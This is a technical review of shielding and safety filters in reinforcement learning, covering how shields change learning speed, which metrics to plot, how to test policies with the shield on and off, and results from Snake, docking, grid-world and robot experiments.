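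In the two-state example, the distance is 0. An agent that proposes "enter" and then "leap" visits A once and B once per episode, with or without the shield, because every action in B ends the episode. The effect builds up in longer tasks. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge of ten cells with a reward at the far end. At each cell it steps forward with probability 0.9 and over the edge with probability 0.1, and a fall ends the episode. Without a shield, the robot spends 15 per cent of its steps in the first cell and 6 per cent in the last. If the shield replaces each step over the edge with a step forward, the robot spends 10 per cent of its steps in each cell, and the distance is 0.13.

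*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* shows that removing the shield can raise the probability of a violation by at most the probability that an override would have occurred, because the agent behaves identically with and without the shield until the first override. The same argument limits how much the shield can change the probability of any other event. The robot on the ledge reaches the end in 35 per cent of episodes without the shield and in all of them with it. The difference of 65 percentage points is exactly the probability of at least one override in ten steps. Even a low override rate can allow a large shift. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of an override, 87 per cent of 200-step episodes contain at least one.

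### What speeds learning up and what slows it down

How much the shield helps on the ledge depends on the fallback action. In the last row of this table, the shield closes the ledge altogether and the robot takes a safe 14-cell detour.

| Setting | Steps per episode | Episodes that reach the reward | Rewards per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 6.5 | 35% | 5.4 |
| Fallback: step forward | 10 | 100% | 10 |
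| Fallback: stay in place | 11.1 | 100% | 9 |
| Fallback: return to the first cell | 18.7 | 100% | 5.4 |
| Ledge closed, detour | 14 | 100% | 7.1 |

Stepping forward nearly doubles the rewards per step because the robot wastes no steps on attempts that end in a fall. The robot also sees the reward in its first episode. Returning to the first cell gains nothing, because a fall also puts the robot back at the start. The detour helps only early on. Once training has reduced an unshielded robot's falls to fewer than about 6 per cent of its steps, it earns rewards faster on the ledge than the shielded robot does on the detour, so the two reward curves cross.

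The row for staying in place assumes that the robot makes a new random choice at every step. A deterministic policy that proposes a blocked action will propose it again if the state hasn't changed, so the robot stands still until exploration or a change in its value estimates leads it to choose an allowed action. Strict shields make this more likely. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper on several agents that share a grid, the more conservative shield often forces each agent to stay in place.

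In experiments by Oh and colleagues, how much filtering sped up training depended on the task. In the Circle task, soft actor-critic with the rollout-based filter converged in substantially fewer steps than any other method, while in the Goal task the gain was small. They suggest that an unfiltered car often hits the wall when driving fast around the circle, whereas the shortest path to the goal often avoids all obstacles anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because the value-based filter also prevented many violations in Circle but didn't speed up training as much.

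A shield that seldom restricts the agent has little effect on learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports only a marginal improvement in a task called Evade, compared with faster learning in other tasks. In Evade, the agent usually had an equally good action available, and the collisions the shield prevented were already unlikely. The paper also warns of problems when episodes are too short for the agent to be sure of reaching its target.

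Shielding also leaves the agent with little data near danger. This matters less for a task policy that keeps its shield than for any component that has to estimate safety. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic, a network that estimates how close an action brings a robot to failure. If the critic's replay buffer holds only the actions of a cautious safety policy, it rarely evaluates the actions that a task requires, such as dragging a bag along a table. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside the task policy. It keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary steps in the buffer for the filter and its critic, while the task policy, which learns with PPO, uses only fresh data. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* instead queries the filter for corrections in artificial states close to obstacles, so no robot has to go there.

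### The experiments of 2017

In early experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. All the reward curves have episodes on the horizontal axis, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

Two of the tasks were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The robot learned by table-based Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, and received a reward for completing the sequence and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. In the 9-by-9 grid, it had to avoid hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The researchers compared an unshielded agent, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations, and a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received a penalty for each correction. Over 100 episodes, the shielded agent learned fastest and its total reward was never negative.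 Only the unshielded agent with the large penalty didn't reach the maximum reward.

All four agents in the 15-by-9 grid had a shield, so comparing them doesn't show how shielding affects speed. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path, and chance could explain part of its advantage because there is only one curve per agent and 100 episodes.

In the third task, a car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network used the car's position and direction to choose among eight headings, while the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car earned a reward for each clockwise step, and a crash brought a penalty and a restart. The unshielded agent improved but was still crashing at the end of training. The agent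 with a post-posed shield and no penalty learned faster and never crashed.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with enough oxygen but no divers on board. It prevented all violations and didn't change the score. The paper doesn't report how often the shield overrode the agent, so it isn't clear whether the shield rarely acted or whether its corrections lost as many points as they gained.

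In the last task, the water tank, the energy cost depended on the water level and had several local minima. Q-learning and SARSA both reached an optimal policy within 1,000 episodes with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

Shielding therefore sped up learning in three of the four tasks that included an unshielded agent. Measuring training in episodes probably exaggerates the gain, at least for the car. A crash ends the car's episode, so an unshielded agent that often crashes gets fewer steps of experience from the same number of episodes.

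### Shields of different strictness in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer tested preemptive shields in two environments based on MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds. They trained shielded agents with a masked version of PPO and unshielded ones with ordinary PPO, and averaged the results over five runs per setting.

In the first environment, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. One shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 1 per cent and the other up to 0.1 per cent, so both kept the agent at some distance from the lava. Both shielded agents reached a high reward early in training with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

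In the second environment, an adversary patrols the grid. The agent gains 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for being caught, and loses 0.01 for every step. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

These results support the idea that a shield lets the agent concentrate on the task. But the shield starts with a complete model of the hazards, while the unshielded agent has to discover them, so part of the gain comes from information that someone had to supply. The comparison of strictness is also narrow, since both thresholds left a usable route to the goal. A stricter shield can reduce reward when the reward lies close to danger, as it did slightly in the Snake game of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement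 Learning* (2022). *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains more generally that a larger permitted region makes the agent more likely to collect high-reward data.

### Shields that change during training

If nobody knows the risks in advance, the program can estimate them while the agent learns. Safety and exploration then conflict, because a cautious shield keeps the agent from collecting data that would show which blocked actions are safe.

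*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies this problem in five environments. The program starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts the outcomes of each action, turns the counts into ranges of plausible probabilities, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses the worst probabilities in each range. If no action meets the 5 per cent risk limit, it permits actions whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest action's. The agent uses Q-learning, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times.

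At first the shield has no data, so almost every action seems too risky. The first update usually changes the shield a lot, which gives the agent a different problem to solve. The agent's reward dropped at that point in three of the five environments, then recovered as the policy adapted.

The researchers also varied the time between updates. The table shows the final policy's average reward, with the probability of an unsafe episode in brackets. In "antlion", the agent walks around a predator and may slip towards it, and in "sinkholes", it looks for goals among holes. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and in "aircraft", it keeps its distance from a passing plane.

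| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) | 14.94 (12.9%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) | 14.99 (10.5%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 14.89 (8.3%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) | 14.81 (7.8%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |

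No update interval was best in every environment. Frequent updates sharply reduced the reward in antlion and improved it in sinkholes. In gravity they made the agent safer but lowered its reward, and in aircraft they made it less safe. The loss from not knowing the probabilities is clearest in gravity. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5 per cent unsafe episodes, while with the default adaptive shield it earned 8.27 at about the same level of safety.

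The number of steps the shield looks ahead also mattered. In the fifth environment, "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and earned a reward of 5.12 instead of 9.57. In gravity, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

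In antlion, maps of the visited states show that the unshielded agent and the agent behind the true shield both wandered around their main route, while agents with an adaptive worst-case shield kept to a few narrow paths. Frequently visited states had narrower ranges of probabilities and therefore seemed safer. For the same reason, caution didn't always make the final policy safer. In aircraft, the worst-case shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had already explored well, although a safer one may have existed.

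When the researchers restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in antlion and gravity. Their remedy is to let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5 per cent of steps. This gives the agent a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one unshielded random action in a 20-step aircraft episode, so the method suits tasks where some safety violations in training are tolerable.

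Other methods handle the changing shield differently:

- *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds the shield's knowledge to the state, including the history of observations and the remaining safety budget. The shielded environment then remains a single MDP even though the set of permitted actions changes.
- Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the model first, build the shield from it, and only then train the agent. The agent faces one fixed problem, but with too few samples the uncertainty is too large to build a shield that meets the safety requirement.
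- *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rebuilds the shield only when the environment breaks one of the assumptions behind it, and pauses the agent while it does so.
- *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns from experience which actions cause undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it reduced the number of training episodes with such behaviour by about 77 per cent compared with unshielded learning. It also had about 70 per cent fewer than SafePadding, an earlier method that counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe. That standard is so strict that SafePadding often finds no safe action at all and lets the agent explore as if it had no shield.

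### What to plot

**Reward against steps.** In a plot against episodes, the ledge robot that returns to the first cell would succeed almost three times as often as the unshielded one, although both earn the same reward per step. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same number of steps, since a fixed number of episodes can give some agents far more experience than others. At each step, they plot the return of the episode containing it, so a long unsuccessful episode appears as a long flat line. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also uses steps, because its shielded episodes were longer early in training. Shielded episodes can also be shorter early in training, which can reverse the bias. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting car's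 early episodes ended prematurely despite heavy corrections, and they grew longer as the corrections became rarer.

**The override rate.** Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define it as

$$\text{override rate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^{\text{sh}}}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{the shield blocks } \pi(s)\}\,\big],$$

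where the term in brackets is 1 at an override and 0 otherwise. The average covers the states that the agent visits with the shield on, so the rate can fall without any change in what the agent proposes near danger. A high rate isn't always bad either. When Stolz and colleagues made a simulated vehicle lighter or gave it stronger acceleration, the override rate rose while the reward stayed similar or improved. With a preemptive shield there are no overrides to count, but the program can log the probability that the unmasked policy gives to blocked actions.

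**Visits near the safety boundary.** For discrete actions, the program can count the steps spent in restricted states, where the shield blocks at least one action. For continuous ones, it can count the steps within a fixed distance of the limit. The override rate is then a product of two numbers:

$$\text{override rate} = \text{share of steps in restricted states} \times \text{share of those steps with an override}.$$

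Suppose the rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent. If the agent still spends 20 per cent of its steps in restricted states, it now proposes a blocked action on 5 per cent of those steps instead of 50, so it has learned to act safely there. If it now spends only 2 per cent of its steps there and still proposes a blocked action on half of them, it has only learned to avoid those states.

**Reward with and without an override.** The program can total the rewards from override steps separately from the rest. In the two-state example with "cross" as the fallback, an agent that enters and leaps earns its whole return at an override. Once it proposes "cross" itself, it earns the same return without any overrides. This split can mislead when rewards arrive late, because a fallback action may prevent a crash now and let the policy collect a reward 50 steps later, which is then counted as earned without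 an override. Running the policy in simulation with a different safe fallback is a more reliable test. In the example, replacing "cross" with "retreat" cuts the leaping agent's return from 7.2 to 1.8.

The plots usually show these patterns:

| What is happening | Reward against steps | Override rate | Steps in restricted states | Reward from override steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to act safely | rises | falls | steady | falls |
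| The fallback does the work | rises | stays high | steady | stays high |
| The agent repeats a useless fallback | flat, with episodes that run to the time limit | high | high, in a few states | almost none |
| The agent avoids the boundary | levels off too low | falls | falls | almost none |
| The shield blocks the best route | levels off too low | falls, or stays high if overrides cost little | high at the blocked route, then often falls | varies |
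| The shield has just changed | drops, then recovers | jumps | jumps | may jump |

Training curves can look almost the same whether the agent is avoiding the boundary or the shield is blocking the best route. If the agent receives an override penalty, the engineer can distinguish the two cases by retraining it in simulation without the penalty. An agent that was too cautious will return to the restricted states and earn more reward, while an agent behind an over-strict shield will improve only if the engineer loosens the shield.

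A drop in reward after a shield update can look like unstable learning, so the plot should mark every update with a vertical line. If the reward doesn't recover before the next update, the shield is changing faster than the agent can adapt. The log should also record how often no action meets the risk limit. If this still happens often after several updates, the shield lacks data, and training the policy for longer won't help unless the agent visits the states where data are missing.

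## Test the policy with the shield on and off

Training curves record the agent and its shield working together, so they can't show what the policy would do alone. An engineer can run the policy again with the shield off, but a crash would have more than one possible explanation. The policy may have come to rely on the shield, or the agent might have crashed even if it had trained without one, because the task is difficult or the reward encourages risk. To distinguish these cases, the engineer needs to compare the policy with that of a second agent that never had a shield.

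### The four-cell test

The engineer trains one agent with the shield and one without, using the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, and then tests each with the shield on and off. For each of the four combinations, the engineer records the reward without any override penalty, the number of violations, and the override rate. With the shield off there are no overrides, but the program can run the shield in the background and count the actions it would have blocked.

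Shield dependence is the loss when the shield goes. For a measure $M$ such as the return or the share of safe episodes, and for either agent,

$$D = M(\text{shield on}) - M(\text{shield off}).$$

An agent trained without a shield usually has a positive $D$ too, because a shield improves most policies. The excess loss, $D_{\text{trained with}} - D_{\text{trained without}}$, is the part of $D$ that comes from training with the shield.

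Suppose the designer in the two-state example penalises the leap, so that it earns −20 instead of 20. The shield replaces "leap" with "cross", and the agent records the action it proposed. "Leap" and "cross" are then both worth 8 to the shielded agent. Suppose it picks each half the time.

| Training | Shield in the test | Return | Episodes with a violation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
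| Without shield | on | 7.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Without shield | off | 7.2 | 0% | 0% |
| With shield | on | 7.2 | 0% | 25% |
| With shield | off | −5.4 | 50% | 25%, counted in the background |

With the shield on, only the override rate distinguishes the two agents. With the original reward of 20, the return would be misleading, because the agent trained with the shield would earn more without it (12.6 instead of 7.2) while breaking the rule in half of all episodes.

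All four cells should use the same starting states, and each row needs several trained agents. The tests with the shield off should run in a simulator. Counting violations per step as well as per episode helps, because an agent without a shield may finish or crash much sooner.

### The Snake experiments

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* applies this test to a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield calculates the collision risk of each possible turn and blocks any turn whose risk is above a threshold.

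The researchers began with a simple Q-learning agent, which they call tabular although it estimates values from a single feature, the distance to the next apple. Its reward was 10 for each apple, 50 for winning and -100 for losing. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and prevented all losses from collisions during training. The researchers then ran each policy for 100 games with the shield on. The agent trained with the shield won 96 games, and the agent trained without it won 54.

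This gap is surprisingly large, given that neither policy could lose through a collision in that test. The agent's only feature, its distance to an apple, may explain the gap. That distance contains no information about the other snake, so an agent trained without the shield can only learn to associate its crashes with approaching or leaving apples. The shield removed those misleading losses from the training data. A network that takes the whole board as input has less need of this help.

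The later experiments used deep Q-learning, with a network that receives the map, both snakes and the apples. There were four kinds of training, each lasting 270,000 steps:

- no shield
- a strict shield with a threshold of 0.01
- the same strict shield with penalties
- a loose shield with a threshold of 0.5, also with penalties

The paper calls a shield with penalties "informed". In each state the snake visits, the algorithm updates the value of every blocked action with a reward of −100.

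The researchers tested two reward functions. The conservative agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. The reckless agent earned 10 per apple and 100 for any win, so it had a reason to approach the other snake. Both lost 100 points for losing a game.

During training, both agents earned more reward with every kind of shielding than without a shield. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers also paused training and ran the current policies for 1,000 games without a shield. In those games, the agents trained without a shield earned more reward and had fewer collisions than those trained with one. An engineer who saw only the training curves would therefore have picked the wrong policy to run without a shield.

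After training, the researchers ran each reckless policy for 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 without a shield. The losses from removing the shield can be calculated from their results.

| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off | Wins lost | Average reward, on | Average reward, off | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 | 95.97 | 78.13 | 17.84 |
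| Strict shield | 906 | 698 | 208 | 93.26 | 39.06 | 54.20 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 | 143 | 97.50 | 60.28 | 37.22 |
| Loose shield with penalties | 925 | 741 | 184 | 96.89 | 45.05 | 51.84 |

With the shield on, the choice of training made no clear difference. The largest gap, 19 games, is only about 1.5 standard errors. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent trained with the strict shield, a gap of nearly ten standard errors. The excess loss is $208 - 43 = 165$ wins. These standard errors account for random variation between games but not between training runs, because each row describes a single trained policy.

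The paper reports only one of the three measures in full. No snake lost through a collision with the strict shield on, but the paper gives the collisions without a shield only as curves. Based on the number of games not won, there were at most 130 of these collisions for the agent trained without a shield and 302 for the agent trained with the strict one. The paper doesn't report override rates, so the shield could have overridden the two agents at very different rates in the tests they won 913 and 906 times.

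### Why the penalties helped only in part

With the strict shield, the penalties reduced the excess loss from 165 wins to 100. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that they didn't reduce it further because they come too early. An unshielded snake gets a penalty of 100 when it crashes, but an informed shield penalises a turn that could lead to a crash several steps later. This may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

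Comparing the two thresholds gives a rough test of this explanation. The loose shield blocks a turn only if a collision is more likely than not, so the turns it penalises should tend to be closer to an actual crash. If distance from the crash were the main problem, agents should have learned safety better with the loose shield, but they did worse. The reckless agent won 741 games after training with the loose shield and 776 after training with the strict one. The conservative agent had clearly fewer collisions after training with the strict informed shield, while the loose one did little better than a shield without penalties.

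The evidence is not conclusive, because the strict shield also penalises more turns, but there is another reason for doubt. If anything, the penalties should be easier to learn from than crashes. A penalty applies immediately to the blocked turn, whereas a crash happens later, and an unshielded agent needs several updates to carry the crash's negative reward back to the decision that caused it.

Another possibility is that the shielded snakes lacked practice in dangerous positions. The penalties teach a snake to avoid a bad turn, but not how to escape after taking one. This can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, the loose shield would have produced the better policy, because it let its snake get closer to danger.

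A cleaner experiment would use the strict shield for both groups. One group would receive penalties for all blocked turns, and the other only for turns that would lead straight into a crash. If the paper's explanation is correct, the second group should have fewer collisions with the shield off.

### Four causes of dependence

A preemptive shield stops the agent from ever falling into the gorge, so nothing corrects its estimate for "leap". If that estimate is above 8, the agent leaps as soon as the shield is off.

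**A blocked action and its fallback have the same value to the agent.** If a post-posed shield replaces "leap" with "cross", the agent has no reason to prefer crossing to leaping. With continuous actions, these ties come from the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

**The agent has learned values only in states the shield allows.** After an unsafe action goes through, the agent may be in a state it has never visited, where its value estimates are guesses. This gap can't by itself cause the first unsafe action if the test uses the same starting states as training, because removing the shield changes nothing until the agent picks an action the shield would have blocked. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* proves this for its own filter under simple robot dynamics. But the gap does affect whether the agent recovers from that first mistake or crashes.

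**The unsafe action earns more reward.** If leaping earns 20 and crossing earns 8, an agent with perfect knowledge will leap. Training without the shield doesn't help, because the agent only learns sooner that leaping earns more.

Each cause leaves a different trace:

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Consequences never experienced | No update has ever changed the estimate for the blocked action (with masking in policy-gradient methods, its logit) |
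| Tie with the fallback | The estimate for the blocked action has moved to the fallback's value, and the override rate stays high with the shield on |
| Missing states | The override rate is low with the shield on, but after one unsafe action the agent rarely recovers |
| Reward favours the unsafe action | The agent trained without a shield also breaks the rule, and earns more training reward when it does |

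Several causes can act at once, so to isolate the effect of missing states, the engineer can let the first unsafe action through in simulation and then switch the shield back on. If most episodes end safely, the first mistake was survivable and the policy had not learned to recover from it. If most still end in a crash, the first unsafe action was enough to cause it, and training the agent to recover will not help much.

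### Dependence in the docking experiments

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* has results in all four cells for a large set of agents. It defines an agent as dependent if it needs the shield to behave safely and succeed, so its return and success drop sharply when the shield is off. The study trained ten agents per setting and ran each final policy 100 times each with and without the shield. In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres a second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears the target.

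The next table shows the share of two-dimensional docking attempts that succeeded for agents trained with proximal policy optimization and no penalties. Two of the shields switch to a backup controller, and two use projection. In each pair, one shield uses a safe set defined in advance, and the other predicts the path under a backup controller.

| Shield | Trained without: on | Trained without: off | Trained with: on | Trained with: off | Excess loss, points |
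|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, safe set | 59.6% | 47.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% | −10.1 |
| Backup controller, prediction | 73.4% | 26.6% | 92.0% | 34.1% | 11.1 |
| Projection, safe set | 61.0% | 37.1% | 95.7% | 23.2% | 48.6 |
| Projection, prediction | 48.7% | 19.8% | 96.1% | 18.8% | 48.4 |

The second row shows that success also fell for agents trained without a shield, from 73.4 to 26.6 per cent. Their average return fell from 1.7 to −22.1, almost as far as that of the shielded agents, which fell from 2.0 to −22.4. This comparison matters because the paper treats the shielded agents' fall in success, from 92.0 to 34.1 per cent, as a learned dependence, which it states can arise only in agents trained with a shield.

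The reward function explains most of this drop. The test return included a penalty for speeding, but the training reward in these settings did not, so neither group had an incentive to slow down. A third group, trained without a shield but with a speeding penalty, docked in 91.0 per cent of tests with the shield on and 92.7 per cent with it off. It averaged about one violation per episode when the shield was off.

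With the projection shields, the excess loss is much larger, but it has a different cause than in Snake. When the shield that predicts the path was turned off, the two groups did about equally badly, at 18.8 and 19.8 per cent. The agents trained with the shield lost more because they had been almost twice as successful with it on. They had learned to work with the shield, which didn't help them without it. In Snake, the two policies were equally good with the shield on, but the one trained with the shield was worse with it off. A single figure for the excess loss can't distinguish these two situations, so a test report should always include all four cells.

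Success also doesn't fully measure safety. In the first row, agents trained with the shield succeeded about as often after it was removed, but they then broke a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

Small differences in the table mean little. The agents trained without a shield apparently had the same training in every row, and their tests with the shield off should also have been the same, yet their success rate in those tests ranged from 19.8 to 47.4 per cent. An excess loss of 10 points is much smaller than that 27.6-point spread.

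The paper concludes that, depending on the random seed, agents "sometimes" become dependent, and it cites the large standard deviations as evidence. This argument doesn't work for success rates, because any yes-or-no result that occurs 34.1 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of 47.4 points, the figure in the paper. The standard deviation would be the same whether every agent succeeded in a third of its tests or a third of the agents always succeeded. Only separate results for each seed would show whether only some agents had become dependent.

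Override penalties helped unevenly, as they did in Snake. With the predictive backup controller, a penalty raised the success rate without the shield from 34 to 46 per cent in two dimensions and from 44 to 92 per cent in three.

Recording the wrong action during training can also cause a large drop in score when the shield is removed. On a simple pendulum task in the same study, agents trained with the shield scored about 988 out of 1,000 with or without it when training recorded the actions they proposed. When training recorded the executed actions instead, which is wrong for this on-policy algorithm, agents scored 851 with the shield and 307 without it. An engineer who finds a large drop should rule out this error before looking for other causes.

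### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that a policy trained through a shield, with no further measures, can fail badly without it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, then tested each policy in 1,000 new layouts. After training with a safety filter alone, the robot succeeded in 98.8 per cent of tests with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. A robot trained without a filter or safety reward succeeded in 51.4 per cent of tests with no filter, so, as in Snake, training through the filter produced the worse policy to run alone. The researchers did not test the robot trained without a filter with the filter on, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtered training improved performance behind the filter.

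Training with both the filter and a safety reward kept success at 92.7 per cent after the filter was removed. The reward seems to account for most of this result, because a robot trained with the safety reward and no filter reached 91.9 per cent. The gap widened when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success at 91.7 per cent for training with both and 87.6 per cent for training with the reward alone, so the filter may have made the policy more robust.

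*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports an even larger failure. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, and the filter prevented all collisions during training. Without the filter, the robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. They also reached every goal, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only task success.

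This paper does the most to separate the causes. One variant uses implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, so it never has to estimate the value of a blocked proposal. Other variants add the filter's corrections in artificial states close to a collision. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision when the filter is off, for the original three robots and for 16 robots running the same policy.

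| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with near-collision states | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with near-collision states | 0% | 7.0% |

With three robots, learning only from executed actions removed most of the collisions, which is consistent with ties with the fallback having caused them. In a crowd of 16, that change made no difference until the training also covered near-collision states. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. Implicit Q-learning, as used here, also imitates the filter's corrections and gives them extra weight. The artificial near-collision states also break ties, because they show the robot which action is right.

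The same paper tested *CBF-RL*'s combination of filter and safety reward on robots that have to accelerate and brake. With the filter off, a single robot collided in 3 to 4 per cent of episodes, depending on how much it could observe. Teams of three robots collided in 23 to 24 per cent of episodes with two obstacles and in 44 to 67 per cent with four. A penalty that nearly removes one robot's dependence on the filter may therefore be inadequate for a team.

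The 2026 evidence from tests with the shield on is more limited, but it agrees with the results from the deep Snake agents. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* trained table-based Q-learning agents to reach their targets on a small grid. The agents did best when they trained with the less restrictive of the paper's two shields or when that shield was added only after training, and they had no collisions in either case. The comparison does not include agents trained with a shield and then run without it.

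Agents trained without a shield can still be unsafe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, they still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment. Results also differ on whether training with or without a shield gives the better policy to run unshielded. Training without a shield did better in Snake and in the navigation task of Yang and colleagues. But in the docking task with a backup controller and a predefined safe set, agents trained with the shield succeeded 83 per cent of the time when run without it, compared with 47 per cent for agents trained without it.

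Some designers do not intend to remove the shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with a safety filter and deploys them with the same filter. The policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. If such a system performs much worse without the filter, that is a reason to make sure the filter never fails, but it doesn't mean that training went wrong.

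## Deploy the policy with the shield on

If a policy will always run behind a shield, the relevant measure is how well the two perform together. An engineer can train the policy with the shield on or add the shield after training. Adding it later is convenient because one shield can serve many policies and training needs no safety model. But a policy trained without a shield has learned which actions work best when every action it chooses is carried out.

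In the two-state example, an agent trained without a shield learns to enter B and leap. If it is then deployed with a shield that substitutes "retreat", it still enters and tries to leap, and earns 1.8. An agent trained with the same shield learns to cross, and earns 7.2. The shield can't correct the first agent's mistake of entering B without a plan to cross, because entering is safe. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the policy trains and runs with the same filter, so it doesn't apply to an agent trained without one.

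### Adding a shield to a finished policy

*Turning Safety into Competence* compares the two approaches. Two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained one group of policies through a learned safety filter. They trained four other groups without it, using established safe-learning methods, and tested those with and without the filter. All the policies met in a tournament, with five training seeds per method. In the table, an arrow shows the effect of adding the filter after training.

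| Training | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
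| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

In the game with equal roles, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The paper states this limit without that restriction, but when one robot attacked and the other defended, the method that was strongest without the filter lost 22 points when it was added and became no safer. The paper attributes this to policies that keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupts them repeatedly. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the override rates that would confirm it.

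Adding a safety filter to a finished policy lowers its return less if the policy already respects the limits. In the simulated drone experiments of *Safety Filtering While Training*, adding the filter to an agent trained with no penalty for violations cut its return by 21.9 points. For agents trained with violation penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the drop was 20.7, 11.9 and 7.7 points. With the filter on, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.1 achieved almost as high a return as one trained with the filter.

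Overrides can also take a policy into states it has seldom seen. This is easiest to see in robots that learn from human demonstrations, because the training data are fixed. Huang and colleagues tested two large pretrained models on a robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path and 20 runs per setting. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with one. But one model's success rate fell from 30 to 5 per cent on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 per cent on the drawer, because the filter pushed the arm off the paths in the demonstrations and the model could not continue from there. The other model's success rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent on the drawer but rose from 35 to 40 per cent on the sponge.

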